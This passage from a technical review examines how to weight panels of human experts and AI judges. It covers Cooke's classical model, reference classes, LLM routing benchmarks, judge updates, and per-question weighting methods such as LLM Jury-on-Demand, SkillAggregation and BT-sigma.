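They also tested whether the experts truly differed in skill. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the experts 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. If the experts differed only by luck, this would happen in about two or three studies.

This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues also treat it as evidence against equal weighting, but that doesn't follow, because the forecast combination puzzle can arise even when experts differ in skill. The out-of-sample comparisons are better evidence on whether to weight experts equally.

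### Does weighting improve single best estimates?

The classical model rewards good probability ranges, but many users want a single number. The working paper *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) compared three ways of producing one. The simplest, an equally weighted average of the experts' medians, was the baseline. The table shows how much closer to the truth each alternative was than the baseline, using the 2020 paper's revised figures where available.

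| Method | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution, using item weights | 58% | 65% |
| Performance-weighted average of the experts' medians | 43% | – |
| Median of the equally weighted distribution | 29% | 46% |

The 58% improvement means that the baseline's typical error was 1.58 times the new method's, so the new method reduced the error by 37%. Likewise, the 65% improvement is a 39% reduction, although the 2020 paper describes it as a 65% reduction.

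Much of the gain came from combining whole distributions, which needs no test questions. In the *Salmonella* example, the true number was 200. A few very high estimates pulled the average of 48 experts' medians up to 533, but the median of the combined distribution was close to 200 with either equal or performance weights. Across all the questions, performance weights reduced the typical error by only another 12% in the 2020 figures, or 18% in the 2019 figures, compared with the median of the equally weighted distribution.

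Even that extra gain may be overstated, because the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to measure the errors. Eggstaff's analysis tested the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. Performance weighting gave a median closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, but these were far from independent because they came from overlapping splits of only 62 studies.

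### Are ten test questions enough?

Ten test questions are enough to identify a very poor expert but not to rank good ones reliably. Cooke simulated an expert with perfectly accurate percentiles and a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert got the higher statistical accuracy score 24% of the time with five test questions and 14% with ten.

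Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between reasonably good scores, such as X's 0.83 and Y's 0.39. The classical model still turns such differences directly into weights, with no shrinkage even when the test is short. If X and Y were equally informative, X would get about twice Y's weight.

Defenders of the method can reply that even a short test can remove the weakest members of a panel, because experts often differ enormously. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Colson and Cooke also found almost no correlation between the number of test questions and the out-of-sample advantage of performance weighting, although most of the studies had similar numbers of questions. Hanea and Nane still recommend at least 15 test questions, instead of the original eight to ten, for a workshop of at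 least a day with up to 35 target questions.

Unlike human experts, AI judges can answer hundreds of test questions without getting tired, so users with enough labelled questions have less reason to test them on only ten.

### Do the test questions resemble the real ones?

The method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the target questions. Hanea and Nane prefer test questions about future results in the same field and treat past results from a neighbouring field as a last resort. In one study, the target question was how a parasite affected a species of oyster it had only recently begun to infect. No data existed, so the analysts based the test questions on other pairings of parasites and oysters.

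Experts' skill may not carry over from one type of question to another, even within the same subject. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depended on each other. They therefore recommend asking test and target questions in exactly the same format.

Cross-validation can't show whether performance on the test questions carries over to the target questions, since it only uses some test questions to predict others. If all the test questions differ from the target in the same way, performance weighting could do well on every split and still favor the wrong experts. The best check would be against the answers to the target questions, but analysts seldom get them. Equal weighting doesn't require relevant test questions, but it assumes that the experts deserve equal weight, which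 users can't check without some kind of test.

### How much depends on the scoring rule?

A different scoring rule can favour different experts. When the true answer exactly equals an expert's median, the classical model counts it as falling in the interval below the median. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, point out that an expert whose median was exactly right on nine questions out of ten could therefore fail the test of statistical accuracy. By the formula above, this expert's score would be about 0.003. Exact matches are rare for most quantities but more common for small counts, especially when the true answer is often zero.

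Cooke uses an example of two weather forecasters to defend scoring a whole set of answers together. Over 1,000 days, each forecasts a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100 and so on up to 95%. The first forecaster's probabilities match how often it rains. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A standard score that adds up daily results favours the second forecaster, by 0.835 to 0.665, even though that forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong.

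Cooke sees this as a reason to reject such scores. But someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do better with the second forecaster, who is always on the right side of 50%. The choice of scoring rule therefore depends on what kind of error matters most. An AI judge that gives only pass-or-fail verdicts also provides no percentiles to score. Cooke's method has a version for yes-or-no events, but according to Hanea and Nane, analysts have seldom used it, and it needs many more test questions.

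### Who has tested the method?

Cooke co-wrote both large recent analyses, and Mazzuchi worked on Eggstaff's analysis and the one with 530 experts. The less favourable results came from Clemen and from Lin and Cheng, who had not developed the method. Cooke replied that Lin and Cheng's 2008 figures often did not match the published data, and that he could not identify six of their 28 studies. He and Colson also report that only Eggstaff's program has been thoroughly checked against the standard software. They found and corrected some errors in it after it was published. The data are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

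Hemming and colleagues provided a newer test from outside Cooke's group, although one of them, Hanea, also co-wrote the favourable guide to the classical model. They used 58 experts' estimates of 13 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would be bleached at the next survey. The experts were in eight groups, and the median combined score across the groups was 0.41 with equal weights. With the best cut-off for both kinds of performance weight, it was 0.50 with global weights and 0.60 with item weights.

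As in the larger analyses, the gain came from narrower ranges, with little difference in statistical accuracy. In some groups, the weighted best estimates were less accurate than those of the median individual. Hemming and colleagues concluded that performance weighting can help but isn't guaranteed to. They also measured the results on the same 13 questions they had used to set the weights, so their study doesn't resolve Clemen's original objection.

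## Which past judgments count as similar?

Grouping past results by broad type of question, such as coding or mathematics, seems to capture most of what they can show about which AI model to trust on a new question. Finer measures of similarity have added little so far. However, most of the evidence comes from models answering questions rather than judging answers, and the two tasks differ in ways that affect what counts as similar. A judge's record also depends on the model version, prompt and rubric, so it can go out of date when any of these changes.

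### One question, several records

Suppose an AI judge must decide whether a clinical trial supports the claim that a drug prevents heart attacks. The trial found a benefit in one group of patients, but the researchers had tested so many groups that one was likely to show a benefit by chance. The question is medical, but the answer depends on a statistical argument. The table shows the records of two imaginary judges.

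| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 83% | 81% |
| Medical questions | 90% | 80% |
| Statistical arguments | 65% | 85% |

C deserves more weight if the question counts as medical, and D deserves more if it counts as statistical. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it as the case where an item belongs to two classes, neither containing the other, and the event of interest is more common in one. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that most other interpretations of probability face versions of the problem, which is usually associated with the view that probabilities are frequencies.

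One remedy is to look only at medical questions that depend on statistics, but there may be so few of them that the evaluator's record mostly reflects luck. Roth and Tolbert point out that, at the extreme, a class of items identical to the new one in every way would be empty.

A user can also combine the two broader records. If a judge's odds of being right are O(medical) on medical questions, O(statistical) on statistical ones and O(all) overall, its estimated odds on questions of both kinds are

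O(medical) × O(statistical) / O(all).

This gives C a 77% chance of being right and D an 84% chance, so D should get more weight. The formula is exact if being medical and being statistical are unrelated among the questions a judge gets right, and also among those it gets wrong. It fails if combining the two creates a difficulty that neither has alone, for example because medical jargon hides the statistical error.

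Past data can't settle which class is right for a single question, but a user with thousands of questions can test the classes against each other. Roth and Tolbert show that when two models make very different predictions about many items, those items can serve as a reference class for finding out which model is wrong. Suppose the user pays for labels on 50 medical questions that depend on statistics. C's medical record predicts 45 correct verdicts, and its statistical record predicts 32 or 33. If C gets 34 right, its medical record is clearly the wrong guide to such questions.

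### Three ways to define similarity

Much of the research on similarity concerns routing, or choosing which AI model should answer a query. A router estimates each model's chance of success from past results and usually picks the model with the highest estimate, sometimes after allowing for cost.

The simplest approach is for people to define question types, sort past questions into them, and calculate each model's accuracy on each type. A rule or another AI model then assigns each new question to a type, and the router picks the most accurate model for that type. This requires relatively few labels, and people can easily inspect the table of accuracies. But a question that fits two types has to go into one of them, and a type can contain both trivial and very hard questions.

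Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models 294 questions of seven types, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee asked each model every question twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. The best single model missed 29 questions that at least one other model got right. Choosing one model for each type recovered 21 of the 29, and choosing by language as well recovered two more.

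These results probably exaggerate the benefit, because Lee chose the models and measured the gain on the same questions, with only 42 of each type. If 14 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, choosing the top scorer for each type would appear to add about six percentage points through luck alone, compared with the measured gain of seven. Real models share many errors, so luck would add less, but some of the gain would probably disappear on new questions. Each type also came from a single dataset, so the study can't separate the effect of the type from that of the dataset.

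Nearest neighbours don't require anyone to define categories. An embedding model turns each past question into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The router does the same for the new question and finds the k past questions with the closest embeddings. It then estimates each model's accuracy as

(y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ)/k,

where yᵢ is 1 if the model was right on neighbour i and 0 if it was wrong. A small k keeps the neighbours similar but leaves more to luck.

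This only works if models perform similarly on questions with similar embeddings. Users can check this with a method from *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025), which compares the models' scores across many pairs of past questions and tests whether they match less closely as the embeddings get further apart. Li found correlations between distance and agreement of −0.82 and −0.88 on two datasets. These came from pairs grouped by distance, which averages out much of the noise, so the relationship is probably weaker for individual pairs. Li also recommends caution when a new question is far from all its neighbours or when the neighbours' results conflict. For an AI judge, either would be a reason to escalate.

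Embeddings can fail when two texts share a subject but differ in what makes them hard. *VDAR-Router* (Tang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two requests to build a website, one for a simple personal page and the other for a site with complex functions. The requests look alike, but a weak model might manage only the first. Conversely, two one-step arithmetic problems can be worded very differently and still be equally easy.

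Tang and colleagues compare descriptions of difficulty instead of the questions themselves. An AI model describes the skills each question requires, such as reasoning, coding or knowledge, and the router finds the 30 past questions with the most similar descriptions. One test question asked for a formula for a sum involving binomial coefficients. Matching by the question's text found problems with similar notation and selected a model that got the answer wrong, while matching by difficulty found problems that required similar reasoning and selected a model that got it right.

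This was a single hand-picked case, but the researchers also estimated the difficulty of many questions from how models had performed on them. Neighbours chosen by description were closer in difficulty to the new question than those chosen by text. On the RouterBench benchmark, switching from text to descriptions raised the router's score from 42.4 to 48.6. That score rewards low cost as well as correct answers, so the gain doesn't show how much accuracy improved. Writing the description and choosing a model took about 1.5 seconds per question, even with a small AI model writing the descriptions.

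A trained predictor learns from past results which features of a question matter. One simple version, logistic regression, estimates a model's chance of being right as

1/(1 + exp(−(a + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d))),

where x₁ to x_d are the numbers in the question's embedding. Training chooses a and the b values separately for each model, so that the formula assigns high probabilities to what actually happened. Unlike nearest neighbours, which normally treat every part of the embedding alike, the predictor can ignore parts that have nothing to do with success.

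But a predictor with hundreds of b values needs many labelled questions, and someone has to retrain it when a model changes. If the embedding contains little information about difficulty, training will leave the b values close to zero, and the predictor will give each model roughly its global accuracy on every question. The predictor may also learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere. When Li tested routers on datasets they hadn't trained on, a simple neural network lost 4.2 points and a router using the 100 nearest neighbours lost 2.6.

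### Why better routers have not done much better

Li's main experiment compared simple and complex routers on ten sets of text questions, scoring each on how well it traded accuracy against cost. Averaging over 100 neighbours scored 52.7, compared with 51.7 for a simple neural network and 51.8 for a more elaborate one that represented questions and models as a graph. Linear regression did slightly better than all three, at 53.1. Choosing models at random scored 40.4. Picking a model that got the question right whenever there was one, which is possible only in hindsight, scored 64.9.

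Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that the top five were almost equally accurate, differing by an average of 0.22 percentage points. For each benchmark, the table shows the accuracy of nearest neighbours, the accuracy of the best method, and how far the best router fell short of perfect choice.

| Benchmark | Nearest neighbours | Best method | Gap on all questions | Gap where at least half the models were right |
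|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.4% | 80.4% | 11.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 68.4% | 68.4% | 14.3 points | 5.7 points |
| EmbedLLM | 67.2% | 67.5% | 30.5 points | 4.6 points |
| R2-Bench | 82.1% | 82.1% | 12.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 86.8% | 86.9% | 11.1 points | 3.3 points |

More data didn't change this much. Lu and colleagues increased the number of training questions from 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger embedding model and trained it specifically for routing. Together, these raised the average accuracy of eight learned routers by 1.24 points, to 69.4%. Nearest neighbours reached the same accuracy with the extra data and larger embedding model, but without the routing-specific training.

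Lu and colleagues attribute this to routers mostly learning which models are strong in general. The routers' choices hardly changed on questions that few models got right, even though the models that succeeded were often not the strongest overall. These hard questions accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers' performance and perfect choices. Part of this follows from how the researchers defined hard questions, since a router is bound to make more mistakes when most available choices are wrong.

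Broad categories may account for much of what routers learn. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. The leading routers were about as accurate as a rule that used the best model for each dataset. On questions that at most three of 20 models got right, two of the leading routers chose a model that answered correctly 23% to 25% of the time. Random choice would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so the routers had learned only a little about these questions.

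Routers cannot close all of the gap to perfect choice, because AI models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Suppose ten models each have an independent 10% chance of answering correctly. At least one will be right 65% of the time, but a router that chooses one model in advance will be right only 10% of the time. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, estimated this effect from 30 answers per question by each of 11 models. If the models' runs are independent, the effect inflates the score for perfect choice by 0.4 points on a set of school mathematics problems, 3.5 on harder mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science.

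Luck explains little of the gap Lu and colleagues found. When they collected ten answers from each model and counted the model as right only if most of them were right, about 93% of the gap remained on the one benchmark they checked. The models therefore have different strengths on individual questions. But as *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean a rule could identify the right model before it answers.

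These results support starting with a table of broad question types, then testing whether nearest neighbours improve on it. A more complex predictor is worth using only if it outperforms both on new questions.

### How judging differs from answering

Perfect choice is an even less useful target for judges. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so perfect choice gets that question right. With nine judges who flip coins, perfect choice would be correct 99.8% of the time, even though their verdicts carry no information. A large gap between a real panel's accuracy and that of perfect choice is therefore weak evidence that better weights would help.

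Similarity must also depend on the answer being judged. A wrong answer to a medical question might contain an obvious contradiction or a subtle statistical error, and a judge could easily catch one and miss the other. An embedding of the question alone would be the same in both cases. In the RankJudge experiments, the type of flaw affected difficulty far more than the subject did. But users don't know the type of flaw before they have a reliable verdict, so they can't use it to look up a judge's record. They can use what they know in advance, such as the subject, the length of the answer and the model that wrote it.

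When judges predict human preferences, questions of similar difficulty may not be similar enough. Tang and colleagues found that using more neighbours generally helped when answers could be marked right or wrong, but had less consistent effects on a dataset of human preferences. They suggest that people's choices also depend on style, length and personal taste. A record based on people who like short answers could mislead a user whose readers prefer detailed ones.

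Lu and colleagues suggest that routers might improve if they could see part of each model's attempt before choosing. A user weighting a panel of judges already has this kind of information, because every judge has given a verdict and often an explanation.

A judge's apparent confidence can still be a poor guide. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a judge score several answers to each prompt and pick the best, then compared ways of choosing a quarter of the prompts to send to a more expensive evaluator. Choosing the prompts with the smallest gaps between scores, where the judge seemed least confident, produced a final result of 0.796, almost the same as the 0.795 from choosing at random. The best possible selection would have produced 0.834. Some large gaps came from prompts where every answer was mediocre and the judge had relied on a superficial feature.

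### When a record goes out of date

Chen stresses that a success rate applies to a whole procedure, including the prompt, the model version, the text-generation settings and the scoring method. For an AI judge, the procedure also includes the rubric. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity test, changing the prompt or rating scale was enough to move GLM-5.3 from first to ninth.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured what happens when users replace a judge but keep the answers the same. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and four successive releases of MiniMax. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 models agreed with the ground truth.

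| Dataset | Items | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, pairs designed to mislead judges | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, human preferences | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM, answers to varied instructions | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical answers | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The larger model was much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. Its lower score on Judge's Verdict could be due to chance. Adding the same number of points to the old record for every type of question would therefore make some of the new estimates badly wrong.

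The MiniMax releases changed much less. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the releases were equivalent, because if two releases gave different verdicts on a fifth of the LLMBar items, the 95% margin of error on the change in accuracy would be about four points.

The software that reads verdicts can affect a judge's record. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, their program counted any first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for answer A. A judge that often used the wrong format would have had a higher or lower measured accuracy depending on how often A was correct.

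The best way to update a record is to run the new judge on the old labelled questions. The labels are still valid if only the model or prompt has changed, so this takes computing time but no human work. Users should also run the old judge twice, to see how much its verdicts vary without any update. When Lee repeated an identical experiment, 5.4% of the results changed, but overall accuracy barely changed because 115 went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. The main risk in reusing old questions is that the new judge may have seen them in training.

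Sometimes users can't rerun old questions, perhaps because they had to delete the texts for privacy reasons. They can then discount the old results with the same reasoning that underlies shrinkage. Let d be the typical change in a judge's accuracy on one type of question after an update. If the old record has n questions and the judge's accuracy is p, the record is worth about

p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p)/n + d²)

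results from the new version. At p = 0.8, 200 old results are worth about 130 new ones if d is two points, which is roughly the largest change between MiniMax releases. The change from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model was typically about 12 points across the four datasets, although some of that was luck. With d at 12 points, 200 old results are worth only about ten new ones, and even an unlimited old record would be worth only 11.

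Some companies update their models without announcing it, so users may not know when to apply this discount. To detect changes, users can rerun a fixed set of labelled questions every week or month. They can also gradually reduce the weight of older results, for example by halving it every three months. With 20 new labels a month, this would give about the same precision as 174 equally weighted results. But this weighting discards useful data when the judge hasn't changed and reacts slowly when it has.

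A new rubric can make the old labels out of date. If the old rubric accepted a correct answer without an explanation and the new one requires an explanation, some answers that used to pass should now fail. Comparing the judge's new verdicts with the old labels would count some correct verdicts as mistakes, so people have to relabel the affected answers first.

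## Do AI panels that weight judges by question beat simpler panels?

Panels that reweight their judges for each question usually beat a plain average, but they beat well-chosen fixed weights by much less, and sometimes not at all. Much of the evidence comes from three systems. LLM Jury-on-Demand learns from human labels which judges to trust on each text, while SkillAggregation and BT-sigma learn almost entirely from the judges' own verdicts.

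In most of these tests, the researchers fitted even the fixed weights separately for each task, such as checking whether a summary is complete. The tests therefore mostly measure how much a more detailed record of the judges' performance adds to their record on the task as a whole.

### Predicting each judge's reliability from the text

Wells Fargo's LLM Jury-on-Demand predicts which judges will come closest to a human expert's score on each item, keeps those judges, and weights them by the predictions. Li and colleagues tested it on summaries and on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before answering a question. The judges scored completeness, relevance and groundedness (how well the source supports the text).

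The system first turns each text into a list of numbers. Some measure length, such as the word count or how long a summary is relative to its source. Others count names, negations and long words, or measure how hard the text is to read. The rest come from embeddings and measure how close the text is to topics such as finance, law or sport.

Each judge has its own predictor, a set of decision trees that takes these numbers as input. Li and colleagues trained new predictors for each combination of task and criterion. The datasets held between about 4,100 and 9,200 labelled items, although the researchers thinned some of them out. They used 60% of the items for training, 20% for choosing the settings and 20% for the final test.

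Keeping three judges worked best for assessing the groundedness of RAG answers, and keeping seven worked best for the completeness of summaries. Choosing the judges matters more than weighting them, because the kept judges get similar weights. For example, two judges with predictions of 0.8 and 0.6 get 57% and 43% of the weight, whereas the log-odds rule would give them 77% and 23%. The predictors need only the text, so a user can save money by querying only the chosen judges.

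Li and colleagues compared the system with a plain average of all ten judges and with three methods that used fixed weights. The first averaged only the judges with the best records, the second used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted human scores, and the third based each judge's weight on its correlation with people. The table shows Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. If there are no ties, it equals the share of pairs that the panel and the humans ranked in the same order, minus the share they ranked in opposite orders. The fixed-weights column shows the best result from the three methods in each row, and choosing the best in hindsight slightly favours them.

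| | Weights by question | Best fixed weights | Plain average | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, completeness | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Summaries, groundedness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Summaries, relevance | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| RAG, completeness | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| RAG, groundedness | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| RAG, relevance | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

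Li and colleagues write that their system had the highest average correlation in all six categories, but in their full results it did worse than every fixed panel on the groundedness of summaries. Excluding RAG completeness, its average lead over the best fixed weights is less than 0.01.

The result for RAG groundedness is more convincing. The researchers repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data and report a p-value of 0.001 against fixed regression weights, which is what ten wins out of ten would produce. The gain is still modest. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.68 means that the panel that weights judges by question orders 84% of pairs as people do, compared with 82.5% for regression weights (tau 0.65) and 79% for the plain average (tau 0.58). Regression weights therefore achieved about 70% of that panel's improvement over the plain average.

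### Why the largest gain may not come from better weights

The lead on RAG completeness is much larger, but the labels are artificial. Human ratings of completeness are scarce, so the researchers deleted sentences from reference answers and gave the shortened versions lower scores. This makes length, which the predictors measure, a strong clue to the correct score.

This could make the panel look skilled even if its judges were useless. Suppose one judge calls every answer complete and another calls every answer incomplete. The predictors would learn that the first judge is right about long answers and the second about short ones. The panel would then follow each judge where its record is good and score well on shortened answers, even though neither judge had assessed anything. Predicting the human score from the text's measurements alone would help check for this, but Li and colleagues'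 baselines don't include it.

Results on human ratings of completeness are mixed. On summaries of Reddit posts, the system scored 0.38, below both the plain average (0.40) and an average of the best judges (0.44). On UniSumEval, which covers nine kinds of text, it beat the best fixed weights, 0.66 to 0.63.

Some of the fixed panels also scored suspiciously low. On RagTruth, one of the groundedness datasets, four judges scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on their own, yet an average of the judges with the best records scored only 0.34. The panel weighted by correlation scored 0.15. As described, that method should give the best judge less than twice the weight of the worst, so the panel should have scored close to the plain average's 0.53. Regression weights scored 0.55, against 0.57 for the full system, so they are probably the fairest comparison.

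### What the predictors learned

The predictors did pick up some real weaknesses. On RAG groundedness, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as two other judges on short answers but much worse on long ones. Long answers were more often partly unsupported, and this judge tended to give them full marks. In one case, it called an answer about Botswana's flag accurate even though the answer mentioned the Okavango Delta, which the retrieved text did not. The system chose this judge least often for long answers and usually chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best on them.

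All three of these judges got worse as answers got longer, which better weights can't fix. Escalating items with low predicted reliability could help, because the predictions tended to be lower when the panel's final score was wrong. But given one good and one bad score from the same judge, the predictors rated the good one as more reliable only 61% to 78% of the time, depending on the judge and task, compared with 50% for guessing.

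Li and colleagues also tested whether the system works on unfamiliar data, by leaving one dataset out of training and testing on it.

| Dataset left out | Weights by question | Fixed panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, relevance | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA, relevance | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MS MARCO, relevance | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| DialSummEval, groundedness | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
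| SummEval, groundedness | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reddit posts, groundedness | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| UniSumEval, groundedness | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The system beat a fixed panel on six of the seven datasets, but that panel was probably weak. The paper doesn't specify which fixed panel it used, but on the three relevance datasets the panel's scores are within 0.01 of the plain average's in the main test. In that test, regression weights scored 0.44 on MS MARCO, much closer to the system's 0.46 than the plain average was.

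On all seven datasets, the system did at least as well with no training on the dataset as it did in the main test, where it had trained on part of it. The differences are small and could be luck. But if the system relied heavily on detailed local records, leaving out the most relevant data should have made it do worse. The predictors may have learned mostly general lessons, such as which judges are strong and which struggle with long texts.

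### Learning question-level weights without labels

Few users have thousands of human labels for each task. In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the weights from the judges' verdicts instead. They posted the first version in October 2024, so the judges they used are weak by today's standards.

The method adds a small language model, GPT-2, which reads each item and estimates the probability s that the correct verdict is "yes". Each judge has two skill values. One, a, is the chance that it says "yes" when "yes" is correct, and the other, b, is the chance that it says "no" when "no" is correct. Together, these give the probability that the judge will say "yes":

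s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b).

Training adjusts GPT-2 and the skill values so that this formula predicts the judges' verdicts as well as possible. This step doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If most judges do better than chance, the truth is what their verdicts have in common, so s should come to track it. The more closely a judge's verdicts follow s, the higher its skill values.

The panel then starts from GPT-2's odds, s/(1 − s). Each "yes" multiplies them by that judge's a/(1 − b), and each "no" multiplies them by (1 − a)/b. This extends the log-odds rule to judges that make one kind of mistake more often than the other. For a lenient judge with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 2.25 and a "no" divides them by six.

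The task-level version gives each judge one pair of skill values for the whole dataset, while the question-level version varies them with the text. The table compares the two versions on three datasets with 8 to 10 small judges. The judges decide whether a dialogue reply contains made-up information in HaluEval, whether an answer is true in TruthfulQA, and which of two answers people preferred in Chatbot Arena.

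| Accuracy | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.16% | 67.47% | 63.93% |
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 76.28% | 68.06% | 63.24% |
| Dawid–Skene, fixed weights without the text | 76.78% | 67.84% | 64.71% |
| SkillAggregation, task-level | 80.83% | 68.74% | 64.22% |
| SkillAggregation, question-level | 81.06% | 68.77% | 64.43% |
| Best single judge | 76.63% | 69.84% | 64.68% |

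Estimating judges' skills by question raised accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. With five larger judges, of roughly 70 billion parameters each, it changed accuracy by −0.09 points on HaluEval, +0.12 on TruthfulQA and +0.06 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena with small judges, the 1979 Dawid–Skene method, which ignores the text, did better than the panel with or without question-level estimates.

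The large gain on HaluEval came mainly from GPT-2. When Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 only to imitate the majority vote, it reached 78.78% accuracy, already higher than the vote itself. It may have learned differences in style between genuine and made-up replies. Adding a model that processes the text helped far more than letting the judges' weights vary with the text.

Shrinkage also helped more than question-level weights on two of the three datasets. It adds a training penalty of (a + b − 1)² for each judge, which pulls a + b towards 1, the value for pure guessing. This stops overconfident judges from dominating the panel. For the task-level version with small judges, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.61 points on HaluEval and 0.67 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.05 on Chatbot Arena.

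On Chatbot Arena, correcting a known bias raised accuracy more than any weighting method did. Some weak judges consistently preferred whichever answer came first. When the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, the accuracy of the plain average rose from 63.24% to 66.82%. With the same correction, question-level weights scored 66.89%. Running both orders doubles the number of queries but needs no labels or training.

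SkillAggregation also needs plenty of data, though most of it is unlabelled. With 1,000 items, its results on TruthfulQA and Chatbot Arena were unstable and didn't always beat a majority vote, although it did well on HaluEval. It also relied on some labels, because the researchers used 250 labelled items to choose the training settings.

On TruthfulQA, the best single judge beat every panel. But a user with 250 labels could not have reliably identified it, because the four most accurate small judges were within about two points of each other.

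### One reliability value or one for each criterion?

BT-sigma, which Qian and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, ranks texts using judges' comparisons of pairs. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a quality score. The further a text's score is above the other's, the more likely it is to win the comparison. BT-sigma adds a value σ for each judge, equivalent to 1/γ in Xu and colleagues' model. A judge with a lower σ prefers the better text more reliably. BT-sigma finds the quality scores and σ values that best fit the judges' stated probabilities.

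A judge gets a low σ if its preferences are sharp and fit a single ranking. It gets a high σ if it often contradicts itself, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Across the eight judges, 1/σ correlated at 0.90 or more with freedom from such cycles on both main datasets. It correlated less strongly with how well the judges matched human opinion, at 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue replies. A judge that always preferred the longer text would never contradict itself, so consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is right.

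Qian and colleagues gained little from fitting a separate σ for each criterion, as the table shows. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings, averaged over four criteria and multiplied by 100.

| | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, judges weighted equally | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| One σ per judge | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| One σ per judge and criterion | 50.6 | 60.0 |
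| Best single judge | 50.4 | 63.7 |

Around three-quarters of the total gain came from making the judgments fit one ranking, a step that treats all judges equally. Most of the rest came from giving each judge a single σ. Giving each judge a separate σ for each criterion added only 0.1 or 0.2 on average. On Topical-Chat, some criteria changed by more than the average, with the correlation for engagingness rising from 63.5 to 65.6 and the one for continuity falling from 56.3 to 54.9. With only 60 dialogues, either change could be noise.

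On Topical-Chat, one judge, Gemma 2 9B, did better alone than the full panel of eight under every weighting the researchers tried. Its ranking correlated with human ratings at 63.7, while another judge, Llama 3.2 3B, never got above 21. BT-sigma reduces the influence of weak judges but doesn't remove them. Li similarly found that the best three judges beat a weighted panel of 38.

### A test with stronger judges

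The judges in the SkillAggregation and BT-sigma experiments were all open models, many of them small. Norris and Yanishevsky (2026), who work at the translation company Smartling, used GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment*. They wanted to know whether a panel could tell which machine translations were free of serious errors and so ready to publish.

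They used logistic regression to fit separate weights for each subject, with 123 labelled segments for logistics translations, 703 for IT and 368 for media. They also tried three prompts, one of which asked judges to rate the editing effort as low, medium or high. When medium counted as publishable, the panel of three standard judges beat the best single judge in four of the nine combinations of prompt and subject, tied in two and lost in three. These results use macro-F1, which counts performance on good and bad translations equally. This is a hard comparison for the panel, since nobody knows in advance which judge will be best.

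Norris and Yanishevsky argue that the weights reflect real differences in reliability between subjects. With the prompt they designed for the task, GPT-5.4's weight was 0.17 for logistics, −1.29 for IT and 0.00 for media. The negative weight means the panel was less likely to approve an IT translation when GPT-5.4 approved it.

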